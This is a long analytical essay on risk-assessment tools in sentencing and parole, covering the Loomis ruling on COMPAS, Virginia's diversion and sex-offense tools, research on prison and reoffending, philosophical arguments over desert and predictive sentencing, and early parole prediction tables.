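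Loomis appealed, arguing that the score violated his right to due process because the formula was a trade secret he could not check, it judged him by data about other people, and it took gender into account. The state's supreme court rejected all three arguments. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that judges may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective, and to set the conditions of probation. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether to supervise someone in the community, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

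The court also required written warnings in every presentence report that includes COMPAS. They tell judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies raise questions about race. (ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants in a Florida county as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants, an analysis that Northpointe disputed.)

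Bradley based the ban on the purposes of punishment. She cited the usual four: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation (an older word for incapacitation). She called COMPAS "a poor fit" for deciding the length and severity of a sentence because it does not address all of them. She also quoted Monahan and Skeem's view that courts should not use risk to give offenders more time than they morally deserve. That makes desert an upper limit, as in negative retributivism, but Bradley gave judges no method for finding that limit in a particular case.

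The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, presents the ruling in its notice *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* as permission to keep using the tool to help judges with sentencing.

### Whether a judge can obey the limit

A Wisconsin judge may use a COMPAS score to assess whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, but not to decide whether the offender goes to prison. For a defendant who could get either probation or prison, these are the same decision. *Punishing Risk* (Collins 2018) makes this objection and adds that prison is more severe than probation, so a score that rules out probation also affects how severe the sentence is.

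The rule would be easier to follow if scores could only count in the defendant's favor. Suppose two people commit identical thefts, and a judge who has not seen their scores provisionally gives each a year in prison. The judge then sees the scores and gives probation to the person who scored 2, while the person who scored 9 serves the year. The second person serves no more than the judge first thought right, which may satisfy someone who treats desert as an upper limit on punishment. But only one of them goes to prison, and the reason is the difference in their scores. The court also did not limit judges to favorable uses. It upheld Loomis's sentence even though Horne had cited the high score as a reason against probation.

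Much depends on what "determinative" means. A judge might give points for the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's record and the risk score, and send anyone with 10 or more points to prison. A defendant with 4, 4 and 3 points would go to prison with a total of 11, but would have only 8 without the risk score. The score would determine the outcome even though it was only one of three factors. A defendant with 5, 6 and 3 points would go to prison even without the risk score, so the score would have no effect, either harmful or useful.

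The court treated Loomis's case as the second kind. Horne had said after the sentencing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and Bradley concluded that Horne had given the score "little or no weight". Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a concurrence, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. But a judge has little reason to consider a score if doing so never changes a sentence, and when it does change one, the judge has relied on the score.

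The warnings may not help much. The Harvard Law Review comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) argues that they don't tell judges how far to discount a score, and that a number can pull a judge's estimate toward it even when the judge distrusts it. Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, complained that the supreme court had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court did not adopt a more enforceable rule, which would withhold the score until the judge had fixed the type and length of the sentence, then release it for setting conditions.

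### Using a tool off-label

Collins calls sentencing an "off-label" use of risk assessment, a term for prescribing a drug to treat a condition it isn't approved for. Parole boards adopted the first actuarial tools of this kind in the 1970s. From the 1990s, prison and probation staff used longer questionnaires to choose security levels, supervision and treatment programs. In both cases, a judge had already decided how much punishment was due. The manual for the Level of Service Inventory-Revised states that it "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

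According to Collins, moving the tools to sentencing also changes the theory of punishment behind them. Corrections staff identify high-risk people to lower their risk, mainly through treatment. A judge can respond to the same score by confining someone for longer, so the aim shifts from rehabilitation to incapacitation. Collins concedes that high-risk prisoners may also face tighter restrictions, but these are meant to reduce reoffending, and nobody claims the prisoners deserve them.

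Tools built for managing offenders can also rank them in an order that has little to do with blame. Most leave out the current offense because it does not help predict the next one. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges, told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could be rated low risk because he has a job, while a homeless drunk would look high risk. Those ratings might be useful to a probation officer, but they would be a perverse guide to sentence length.

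The designers' intentions cannot settle the matter, though, and Collins accepts that off-label medicines often do good. Defenders of risk assessment reply that judges have always predicted reoffending and that the tools only help them do it better. They cite *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that anyone who passes sentence must predict the offender's future conduct. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state legislatures, permits longer sentences for high-risk offenders, although its drafters stress that they do not encourage such sentences.

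Kansas wrote such a rule for juveniles convicted of felonies. From July 2017, those with low or moderate scores faced up to fifteen months and those with high scores up to eighteen. Because the legislature assigned the score to sentencing, the complaint that it is being used outside its intended purpose has less force here. A critic must argue that risk should not lengthen sentences at all.

### An argument against every theory

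Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024) argue in *Does predictive sentencing make sense?* that no plausible theory of punishment supports predictive sentencing, which they define as lengthening a prison term just because the forecast of reoffending or rearrest is high. Their argument applies equally to forecasts from software and to a judge's hunch. They consider the theories one at a time, so a defender of predictive sentencing needs to show only that one of them supports it.

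Their case against consequentialism has two premises. The first is that the practice makes sense on a consequentialist theory only if giving longer terms to people with high forecasts leads to better consequences. The second is that it does not. The first premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the second, which is a claim about crime statistics.

Their main support is David Roodman's 2017 review, *The Impacts of Incarceration on Crime*, which concluded that the best estimate of the effect of additional incarceration on crime in the United States is zero. Roodman separates three effects. Longer terms deter little, partly because many people who commit crimes care much less about the distant future than about the present. If someone gives each year 80 percent of the weight of the year before, the sixth year of a sentence counts about a third as much as the first. Incapacitation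 works, since people in prison cannot burgle houses. But prison can also lead people to commit more crime after release, for example because prisoners learn from one another, and Roodman estimates that this increase cancels out the crime that confinement prevents.

Castro and colleagues also cite Helland and Tabarrok's study of California's three-strikes law. The law deterred about 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of about $4.6 billion, or roughly $148,000 per crime. A later estimate by Klick and Tabarrok suggests that the same money spent on police would have prevented about a million crimes. This is good evidence that very long sentences are a wasteful way to deter crime, but weaker evidence about risk scores, because courts that lengthen terms for high-risk offenders mostly hope to incapacitate them. A judge also cannot spend the savings from a shorter sentence on police.

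### Do longer sentences reduce crime?

Research since Roodman's review gives some support to his skepticism. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich et al., 2021) pooled 116 studies and found that prison does not reduce reoffending compared with sanctions such as probation, and may slightly increase it. *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism* (Loeffler and Nagin, 2022) reviewed studies in which near-random factors, such as which judge was assigned, affected who went to prison. Most of these studies found that prison had little effect on later offending. Where it did reduce offending, the prisons mostly emphasized rehabilitation.

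Loeffler and Nagin's finding helps Castro and colleagues less than it first appears to. Roodman's estimate of zero holds only if prison causes enough crime after release to cancel the crime that confinement prevents. If prison leaves later offending about the same, a longer term reduces total crime by whatever the person would have committed outside during the extra months.

Two studies bear more directly on the length of sentences. *How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending?* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2021) used cutoffs in North Carolina's sentencing guidelines, where a small difference in criminal record leads to a much harsher sentence. A year in prison lowered the chance of a new assault within three years of conviction by 38 percent, and of a new property offense by 24 percent. Part of that reduction is incapacitation, because the three years include the time in prison. *Length of Incarceration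 and Recidivism* (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2022) found that federal offenders sentenced to more than ten years had about 29 percent lower odds of reoffending after release than similar people with shorter terms, but it found no clear difference for sentences of five years or less, the range in which Zilly's sentence fell. The commission compared matched groups, so unmeasured differences between them could explain some of the result.

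All of these are averages, but a consequentialist who uses risk scores wants to confine people whose risk is far above average. Suppose 100 prisoners could each serve an extra year. If free, 20 of them would commit five crimes each during that year, and the other 80 would commit 40 in total. Confining all 100 would then prevent 140 crimes. Suppose the extra year also makes each prisoner commit 1.4 more crimes after release, which adds 140. The average effect is zero, as Roodman estimates. But confining only the 20 frequent offenders for the extra year would prevent 100 crimes and cause 28, a net reduction of 72.

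Vollaard (2013), in *Preventing Crime through Selective Incapacitation*, studied a Dutch law that let courts give prolific offenders sentences about ten times the usual length. Thefts fell sharply in the cities that used the law, but the returns diminished as they applied it more widely. Dutch courts selected these offenders by their criminal records, which are a better guide to how many crimes someone will commit than a high COMPAS score. A high score mainly indicates that the person resembles others whom the police later arrested. In ProPublica's Florida data, only 20 percent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so.

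So the second premise is too strong. The evidence gives reason to doubt the value of adding years to sentences in general, and a consequentialist must also count the harm to the prisoner and the expense to the state of each year. But the evidence does not show that longer terms for high-risk offenders never do more good than harm.

### Hanlon's speeding fine

The argument against retributivism is better, because it does not depend on crime statistics. The police catch a driver named Hanlon speeding, and a court learns that he will probably do it again. A retributivist sets his fine by the danger he caused and how much he was to blame. Castro and colleagues point out that his future speeding put nobody in greater danger on this occasion. The forecast does not show that he was more to blame either. Hanlon might speed because of a brain lesion that he knows nothing about, or because he is a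 rational man who speeds whenever he thinks he can get away with it. The forecast could be the same in both cases, but in the first he deserves a smaller fine or none.

The COMPAS questionnaire makes the lesion example less far-fetched. Defendants answer questions about how old they were when their parents separated, whether they grew up with foster parents, whether a parent had a drug problem or went to jail, and whether friends or relatives in the neighborhood had been victims of crime. Suppose two men commit the same burglary and have the same record, but one grew up in foster care with a father in prison and scores 8, while the other had a stable home and scores 4. If their childhoods affect their blame at all, the first man probably deserves less punishment. A judge who gave him a longer sentence because of his score would be adding time for facts that his lawyer would offer as reasons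 for a shorter one.

How often this happens is unclear. Northpointe's guide, which Bradley cites, describes the risk scores as based largely on criminal history, with limited use of facts such as drug use and criminal associates. The family questions may therefore affect the ratings of treatment needs more than the risk scores. Because the formula is secret, a judge who sees a score of 8 cannot tell whether they raised it. Some retributivists, including Michael Moore, also deny that an unhappy childhood excuses a crime merely because it helped cause it. On that view the two burglars deserve the same punishment, so there is still no reason to punish the first more.

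Criminal history could more plausibly link risk to desert, since some retributivists think that earlier convictions increase blame. But the report on Loomis listed twelve earlier arrests, and an arrest does not establish wrongdoing. A retributivist who wants to count convictions can find them in the file and does not need a forecast.

Character-based retributivism might better support using COMPAS scores at sentencing. The COMPAS questionnaire includes the statement "A hungry person has a right to steal", and a high score that reflected agreement with such statements could be taken as evidence of bad character. Castro and colleagues give the usual reply that the criminal law punishes acts, not character. They suggest calling punishment added for a high score "pretributive". Retributive theories based on forfeited rights or unfair advantage also fail to justify the added punishment, because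 the chance of another theft neither adds to the rights a thief has violated nor increases what he gained.

### Mixed theories, censure and moral education

Castro and colleagues argue that predictive sentencing fails both halves of Hart's mixed theory, since it does not reduce crime and does not make sense in retributive terms. They say the same of negative retributivism. The retributive half of this objection asks too much, because in these theories desert only has to permit the sentence. If a burglary deserves at most fifteen months and the judge would normally give nine, a forecast that raises the sentence to twelve stays within the limit, and prevention can supply the reason for the extra three months. The objection to mixed theories therefore depends on the same disputed evidence about crime. (Virginia's practice of diverting low-risk offenders from prison uses risk within a deserved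 range in the other direction.)

Under a censure theory, the state would have to be entitled to blame people for being disposed to offend. Castro and colleagues think this would justify punishing people who are prone to a crime but never even plan it. A defender could restrict the principle to people already convicted of a crime, which avoids the worst cases. But the extra blame would still fall on some people who were never going to offend again, because courts cannot identify them from a score.

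On moral education theories, punishment benefits offenders by teaching them that they did wrong. Castro and colleagues object that longer sentences do not teach valuable lessons and may teach bad ones. Loeffler and Nagin's review suggests that this is too sweeping if the prison offers good programs. The better objection is that a forecast of rearrest does not measure how long someone needs to learn. A man with a high score might respond to a three-month course, while someone who scored low might remain unrepentant for years.

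Castro and colleagues also consider the theory that offenders consent to punishment by knowingly breaking the law. They reply that most thieves don't know a forecast could lengthen their sentence. Kansas could answer that objection by publicizing its rule, but they add that nobody could reasonably consent to a practice that has no other justification. This second reply works only if their arguments against the other theories succeed.

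### Whether the extra time is punishment

Castro and colleagues' last argument is meant to work even if longer terms reduce crime. Following the philosopher David Boonin, they define legal punishment as authorized, intentional harm that expresses disapproval and responds to an offense. Extra months given for a high risk score respond to crimes that the person has not committed. They conclude that these months are not legal punishment, so no theory of punishment could justify them. They allow that a consequentialist theory of crime control might justify them.

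A consequentialist can accept that and still ask whether holding Zilly for another six months does more good than harm. The answer is the same whether we call the six months punishment or crime control. In the essay that set out his mixed theory, Hart warned against using a definition of punishment to cut off debate about what justifies it. He called this move the "definitional stop".

The definition may also rule out more than Castro and colleagues intend. If a judge gives a burglar four years instead of one as a warning to others, the extra three years are a response to burglaries that other people might commit, so by the same reasoning they are not punishment. Yet Castro and colleagues treat deterrence as a possible aim of legal punishment. They could reply that all four years are a response to the burglary and that deterrence only helps to set the number, but a defender of predictive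 sentencing could make the same argument with risk in place of deterrence.

Their point is stronger in law. If Zilly's extra six months counted as crime control, he could demand safeguards like those in *Salerno*, and perhaps release as soon as the danger had passed. The state would also face a version of Mayson's question about equally dangerous people it leaves alone. Wisconsin did not have to provide the safeguards or answer the question because it called the whole term a sentence.

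### Scores for allocating treatment

None of this is a reason against using scores to decide who gets treatment, a use Castro and colleagues endorse. They cite a study of a cognitive behavioral program, which teaches people to notice and change the thinking that leads to crime. High-risk people who completed the program had recidivism rates 50 percent lower than comparable people who did not take part, though some of the difference may reflect the motivation of those who finished. A broader analysis that Collins describes found that correctional programs lowered recidivism by 19 percent among high-risk offenders and raised it by 4 percent among low-risk ones.

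A retributivist can accept this use as long as the treatment does not make the sentence harsher than the offender deserves. That condition is easy to break. If a prison drug program lasts eighteen months and a thief deserves only twelve, a judge who wants him to finish the program has to add six months, the same amount that COMPAS added to Zilly's sentence. Kansas allowed judges to extend a high-risk juvenile's probation by up to six months for this purpose. In *Tapia v. United States* (2011), however, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges cannot lengthen a prison term so that the offender can complete a treatment program.

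## Virginia: using risk to divert offenders within deserved limits

Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, but it gave them no way to work out first how much punishment an offender deserved. In Virginia, court staff first calculate a recommended sentence from the crime and the criminal record, and a risk score then affects whether the offender may serve less. Defenders of risk assessment can best answer the charge that it abandons desert by pointing to this kind of procedure, in which desert can set the limits of the sentence while risk determines where the sentence falls within them.

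### Finding the lowest-risk quarter

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85 percent of their terms and lengthened sentences for violent crime. The longer terms would require more prison beds. To free beds, the legislature asked a new sentencing commission to find the 25 percent of prison-bound drug and property offenders who posed the least risk, so that judges could punish them without sending them to prison. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission had a points formula by 1996 and extended it statewide in July 2002 for felony larceny, fraud and drug cases.

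*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how the commission built its risk assessment. Staff studied a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years of a person's return to the community. Being under thirty added 13 points, and five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added 9. Slides from the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission show 11 points for larceny, 3 for a drug offense or fraud, and 8 for being male. They also list irregular work and never having married by age 26 as risk factors. A 25-year-old man with no record therefore started with 21 points before any were added for his offense. The commission later replaced the formula with one for drug offenders and another for larceny and fraud, and dropped the items on work and marriage.

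A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the guidelines worksheets to get a recommended range. If the range involves jail or prison, the same official completes the risk worksheet. If the score is low, the cover sheet is marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" just below the range. The alternative is probation or a shorter term in jail for someone facing more than twelve months in prison, and a punishment without confinement for someone facing jail. The tool does not apply to anyone with a current or earlier violent felony conviction, to people who sold an ounce or more of cocaine, or to crimes with a mandatory minimum.

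Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, but they must give written reasons for a sentence outside them. When the box is checked, both the ordinary range and the alternative count as following the guidelines, so a judge can ignore the check without explanation. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, 49 percent of the 4,225 offenders assessed in fiscal year 2025 had a check. Judges gave an alternative to about half of those, so roughly 24 percent of everyone assessed was diverted on the tool's recommendation. That is close to the quarter the legislature wanted, although judges chose these offenders from a low-risk group about twice as large.

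### A second tool that raises the ceiling

Virginia's tool for sex offenses, by contrast, permits longer sentences for higher-risk offenders. The commission built it from the records of 579 offenders to predict rearrest for another sex offense or other crime against a person within five years. A score below 28 does not change the recommended range. The top of the range rises by 50 percent for scores of 28 to 33, by 100 percent for scores of 34 to 43, and by 300 percent for scores of 44 or more, while the bottom and the midpoint stay the same.

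Suppose the ordinary range for an assault is two to four years. Under the guidelines, a man who scores 20 faces at most four years, while a man who scores 44 faces up to sixteen for the same act. If four years is the most that the assault deserves, sixteen is far too much. The commission could reply that the ordinary range describes usual sentences and that the limit of desert is higher, but that would mean the range is not a desert limit for thieves and drug offenders either, and the defense of the diversion tool requires such a limit.

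Judges seldom impose sentences in the added part of the range. In the commission's figures for 2025, 133 people had scores that raised the upper limit of their range, and judges sentenced only about 8 of them above the original limit.

### Limiting retributivism from Morris to Slobogin

The theory behind the defense, limiting retributivism, comes from Norval Morris's *The Future of Imprisonment* (1974). Morris opposed open-ended sentences and wanted the judge to fix each term at the outset, within the range that desert permits. He added a principle of parsimony, that punishment should be no more severe than its purposes require, so a judge who cannot say what the last six months of a sentence would achieve should leave them off.

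Minnesota adopted guidelines of this type in 1980. *Preventive Justice* (Slobogin, 2021) reports eleven categories, with ranges about 20 months wide for lesser felonies and about 120 months wide for the most serious. The Model Penal Code now takes the same approach. As Lewis quotes it, no "crime-reductive or other utilitarian purpose" can justify a sentence outside the range proportionate to the offense, the harm to the victim and the offender's blameworthiness. The code lets judges consider risk within that range if the risk assessment tool is "sufficiently reliable".

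This answers much of the criticism of predictive sentencing, because the forecast only helps to choose among sentences that desert already permits. But the wider the range of permitted sentences, the less desert determines the final one. Risk can add up to 20 months in a range of 24 to 44 months, and can double the sentence in a range of 10 to 20 years.

Slobogin would go further than Virginia or the code. The legislature would set sentence ranges according to blame, and the prosecutor and judge would decide only which range applies. A parole board of risk experts would then decide how much of the range the person serves. The board would have to release people at the bottom of the range unless a validated tool showed a high risk of violent crime, and it could depart from the tool's result only in unusual cases. Slobogin thinks that without such a rule, officials keep people locked up "just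 in case", because they can lose their jobs if someone they release reoffends. One audit of three states' prisons estimated that about half the prisoners would go free if danger were the only reason to hold them.

Slobogin wants fewer and broader sentencing ranges than most guidelines have, because judgments of blame are imprecise. Some polling suggests that the public agrees. Well over half of the respondents in a 2012 Pew poll accepted that it doesn't matter whether a nonviolent offender serves 18, 24 or 30 months, as long as that person is less likely to commit another crime. But in a 2006 survey, 81 percent called it "very important" that punishment fit the crime. The two answers are consistent if people care about large mismatches between crime and punishment but not small ones, which is roughly what limiting retributivism holds.

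### What Virginia's judges did with the scores

Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were alike in age, record and recommended sentence. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation to divert therefore affected sentences, but judges followed it in only 44 percent of cases, and they diverted 16 percent of the people who weren't recommended for diversion. One Virginia judge, asked about the risk scores, replied, "I also don't go to psychics". In a later study that Slobogin cites, judges overrode 40 percent of the recommendations.

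Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the state adopted the tool. They found no net change in how many eligible defendants went to jail or prison, or for how long. But sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had written a rule that could only help defendants, but judges seem to have treated an unchecked diversion box as a reason for a harsher sentence.

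The sex-offense tool could only raise sentence ceilings, yet the average sentence for rape fell by about 24 percent after its introduction. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made a lenient sentence easier to defend. A statute that lets risk count in only one direction therefore doesn't reliably show how judges will use it.

Crime did not fall either. In the main estimate, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, and most of the alternative estimates showed no clear change. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety. They considered whether prison had made people more likely to reoffend, but in their data confinement reduced reoffending for up to seven years.

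Weak prediction may be part of the explanation. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.579 for the tool, so if we pick one person who went on to reoffend and one who did not, the first has the higher score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A machine-learning model with many more inputs reached only 59 percent, so a better formula would hardly have helped. The people assessed had all committed similar low-level crimes, which makes them hard to tell apart.

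Stevenson and Doleac put more weight on how judges treated young defendants. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and the same recommended sentence. The younger defendants' sentences were also nearly a quarter shorter, according to the appendix. Some of this could come from judges ignoring age, because youth adds so many points that an older person with the same score usually has something else against them, such as a longer record. The recommended sentence captures only part of that difference. But judges clearly did not follow the formula in counting youth as a reason for confinement.

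If judges had followed the tool's recommendations and kept every low-risk defendant out of confinement, the share of eligible defendants going to jail or prison would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. That supports Slobogin's case for binding rules. But young defendants would have fared worse relative to older ones. Their incarceration rate rose by about 4 points relative to older defendants' after the tool was introduced, and it would have risen by between 8 and 16 points if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, depending on how one defines following them.

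But leaving the choice to judges doesn't reliably keep sentences in line with desert. Black defendants received sentences about 15 percent longer than other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, a difference that no theory of desert supports.

### Facts that count in opposite directions

Age is the clearest example of a fact that can both reduce blame and increase risk. Stevenson and Slobogin named *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* after this problem. Other common inputs raise similar problems.

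| Fact about the offender | Effect on punishment under desert | Effect on punishment under risk |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | Lowers it, because immaturity reduces blame | Raises it, because young people reoffend more |
| Earlier convictions | Disputed | Raises it |
| Mental illness | Lowers it if the illness weakened understanding or control | Raises it in tools that count illness as a risk factor |
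| Poverty | Disputed, but lowers it on some views | Raises it through items such as unemployment |

A judge who sees only a total score can count the same fact twice, in opposite directions. Suppose a judge takes four months off a twelve-month sentence because the defendant is nineteen, then sees a high score and adds them back. If the score is high because the defendant is nineteen, the judge has unknowingly undone the first decision. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) warns that judges who don't know what a score contains are likely to contradict their own reasoning in this way. Judges in Virginia can see the worksheets, so they can avoid this mistake, but the cover sheet shows only the box.

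Earlier convictions are harder to place, because retributivists disagree about them. Brand's *Character and Repeat-Offender Sentencing* sets out four positions. If a burglary normally deserves twelve months, a flat rate gives twelve months for every burglary, regardless of the offender's record. With a first-offender discount, the first burglary might get eight months and all later ones twelve. Under progressive loss of mitigation, the discount shrinks with each conviction, so the sentences might be six, eight, ten and then twelve months from the fourth burglary on. A recidivist premium keeps adding time, so the sentences might be twelve months, then fifteen, then eighteen.

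Brand lists Antony Duff among the writers who find no form of extra punishment for repeat offenders compatible with retributivism. Andrew von Hirsch defends a discount for first offenders but rejects a premium for repeat offenders. Richard Frase and Julian Roberts accept a discount followed by a premium with a low cap. The federal sentencing guidelines state that a defendant with a record is "more culpable than a first offender".

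Many people who favor the premium seem to reason that repeated crimes reveal bad character, and that worse character makes the latest crime more blameworthy. Brand thinks this argument is coherent but needs evidence that the relevant traits exist and are more common among people with longer records. Brand is not optimistic about finding that evidence. A retributivist who accepts a discount can partly agree with risk tools by letting the first conviction or two affect the sentence. But a tenth conviction may still improve a forecast when it no longer affects blame. Recent arrests, which Virginia's formula also counted, would have no place in a desert calculation.

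### Two burglars, five sentences

This invented example is not set in Virginia, where the diversion tool doesn't cover burglary. A 19-year-old and a 45-year-old break into a house together and play equal parts in the crime. Each has one earlier conviction for theft. A tool gives the 19-year-old a 55 percent chance of rearrest within three years and the 45-year-old a 15 percent chance. The difference is due entirely to their ages. Burglaries like this one deserve six to fifteen months.

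| Sentencing rule | 19-year-old | 45-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Desert alone | 8 months | 12 months |
| Risk alone | 30 months | probation |
| Risk within one range for the crime (6 to 15 months) | 15 months | 6 months |
| Risk within a range lowered for youth (4 to 10 months) | 10 months | 6 months |
| Risk used only to reduce the deserved sentence | 8 months | probation |

A judge who considers only desert gives the younger man less time because he is less mature, while one who considers only risk gives him thirty months, twice the maximum the burglary deserves. Under the three remaining rules, sentences stay within that maximum, which is a real improvement. Under the last, no one receives a longer sentence than the judge would have given on grounds of desert.

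Yet under every rule that uses risk, the less blameworthy man serves more time. Defenders of limiting retributivism usually have to justify different sentences for equally blameworthy people. Here they would have to justify a longer sentence for the less blameworthy man. They can say that neither man gets more than he deserves and that nobody is entitled to a particular place in the range. That answer is consistent, but the 19-year-old would have to accept a longer sentence than his partner's because of his youth, which is also what made him less blameworthy.

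Slobogin's rule would probably avoid this result. It holds people beyond the minimum only if their risk of violent crime is high, and the 55 percent is the chance of rearrest for any crime. If the younger man is unlikely to be violent, both men would be released after six months, or he would be released after four if the range is lower for youth. The choice of which outcome to predict would affect his release date more than the theory behind the range.

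### Lewis's argument for helping the disadvantaged first

Lewis argues that limiting retributivism, taken seriously, counts against risk-based sentencing. Lewis grants for the sake of argument that limiting retributivism is the right theory, that the scores reliably show each person's risk, and that courts use them only to shorten sentences. The remaining question is who should get the reductions. Suppose two men of thirty commit the same theft and have the same record. One owns a house and has a steady job, and the other is unemployed and grew up poor. The tool rates the homeowner a lower risk, and the state can afford to divert only one of them. Virginia's original formula would have favored the homeowner, whereas Lewis would divert the poorer man.

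Lewis assumes that we use ranges because nobody can know exactly how much punishment a crime deserves. But perhaps no exact amount exists, and any sentence between six and fifteen months is as fitting as any other, just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who is not. Slobogin could take this view and reply that a judge who picks ten months isn't guessing at the exact amount deserved. This reply helps more in the middle of the range than at the edges, where someone must still judge that fifteen months is acceptable and twenty is not.

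Lewis infers from this uncertainty that existing guidelines cannot ensure that sentences fall within the deserved range. Virginia provides some evidence, since its commission states that the guidelines recommend terms for violent offenders up to six times as long as similar people served under the old parole system. Offenders did not come to deserve six times as much punishment in 1995, so unless the deserved range is very wide, either the old terms were too short or the new ones are too long. Slobogin can accept this criticism because the proposal calls for new ranges. A legislature could make the same mistakes when setting them, but releasing most people at the bottom of their range would limit the harm if that range is too high.

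Lewis next argues that judges should much prefer punishing people too little to punishing them too much. Negative retributivists should find this easy to accept, but a positive retributivist such as Michael Moore might object that a lenient sentence also fails to do justice. Slobogin's presumption of release already favors leniency. But judges cannot use this preference alone to choose between the homeowner and the poorer man, since both might be serving too much time.

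That choice depends on Lewis's claim that social and economic disadvantage should reduce a person's liability to punishment for most crimes. One reason is that avoiding theft is harder for a man with no income than for a man with a salary. Critics can answer that most poor people don't steal, or that hardship explains a crime without excusing it. Virginia's judges seem to have had some sympathy with Lewis's claim. In Stevenson and Doleac's appendix, unemployed defendants got sentences about 9 percent shorter than employed defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, though this comparison has the same weakness as the one for age.

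Slobogin would probably reply that if disadvantage reduces blame, the range should reflect it. The poorer man could have a range of four to ten months and the homeowner one of six to fifteen, and risk could then guide the sentence within each range. This is a good answer to the charge that risk-based sentencing ignores disadvantage. But if the risk score counts unemployment, the same circumstance that lowered the poorer man's range also pushes his sentence toward ten months. A designer who wanted to keep judgments of blame and risk separate would have to remove such items, as Virginia eventually did.

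Removing them may not be enough. Lewis concludes that reductions should go to the least advantaged, which conflicts with risk-based sentencing because these people also tend to have the highest risk. Criminal records account for much of that pattern. In Virginia, the items that contributed most to the gap between Black and white defendants' scores were earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status, and the revision removed only two of them. Lewis sets aside the broader debate about earlier convictions but thinks much of the argument applies to them too.

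The most serious objection is about victims. Suppose the state can release ten people a year early. If it picks people with a 10 percent chance of committing a crime that year, it should expect one to do so, and if it picks people with a 50 percent chance, it should expect five. Slobogin could say that four more victims are a lot of harm to accept to correct a possible excess of punishment, especially if they live in the same poor neighborhoods as the people released. Lewis replies that such estimates leave out crimes inside prison, the new offenders who take over from those locked up, and the damage that mass imprisonment does to those neighborhoods. These omissions make the difference of four uncertain, but they don't show that it is zero. The reply is strong for drug sales, where a replacement may appear within days, but weaker for violence, which is the only risk that would keep someone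 past the minimum under Slobogin's proposal.

Lewis's argument gives priority to people whose circumstances reduce their blame, but it also leaves risk a smaller role, because many of these people will be equally disadvantaged. If both thieves were poor and unemployed, the state could still give the one place to the man with the lower risk score.

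## Parole boards: from the federal guidelines table to statistical forecasts

A parole board decides how much of a sentence a person serves in prison. The Pennsylvania Parole Board's *Parole 101* explains that a judge in that state sets a minimum term and a maximum at least twice as long, and the board may release the person at any time between the two. If the burglar from the invented case gets two to four years, the board decides how much of the last two he spends in prison. A court has already judged his crime by then, so the board has to decide whether the court has settled what he deserves or whether desert should still affect his release.

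### Burgess and the first prediction table

At its height, parole was part of an effort to reform prisoners. Officials believed they could diagnose and treat crime, and a judge could not know at sentencing how long the treatment would take. Parole boards relied on clinical impressions to judge whether someone had reformed, with no rules about what information to use. Van Ginneken notes that researchers later criticized these judgments as unreliable and poor at predicting crime.

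In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess proposed a more systematic method. He studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and chose 21 facts about them, including their work records, offenses and conduct in prison. A man got one point for each fact that put him in a group with a below-average rate of parole violations. Among men with 16 or more points, 1.5 percent had violated parole, compared with 76 percent of those with 2 to 4 points. Illinois began using the method in the 1930s, but few other states followed until the 1970s.

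One of the 21 facts was a man's "social type", such as hobo, ne'er-do-well or gangster, so Burgess's forecasts relied partly on judgments of character. But he used them to predict behavior, and the table did not record how much punishment a man deserved.

### Reading a row of the federal table

By the early 1970s critics were attacking the federal parole board for deciding cases without giving reasons. Researchers led by Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins studied the board's past decisions and found that these depended mainly on the seriousness of the crime, the risk of reoffending and conduct in prison. They made the first two factors the axes of a table and filled in the cells from the board's past practice. The U.S. Parole Commission, which replaced the board in 1976, kept the table.

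Each row of the guidelines table covered a level of offense severity, and each column covered a band of the Salient Factor Score, a points total in which a higher number meant a lower risk. Most of the points depended on the person's criminal record, including earlier convictions, terms in custody and failures on parole. Heroin dependence also counted. Each cell gave the range of months that a prisoner with good conduct would normally serve. Officials could go outside the range if they gave reasons.

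The commission changed the months several times. These two rows come from the version it used in the 1980s.

| Offense severity | Very good risk | Good risk | Fair risk | Poor risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category Five, which included robbery | 24–36 months | 36–48 months | 48–60 months | 60–72 months |
| Category Six, the next more serious | 40–52 months | 52–64 months | 64–78 months | 78–100 months |

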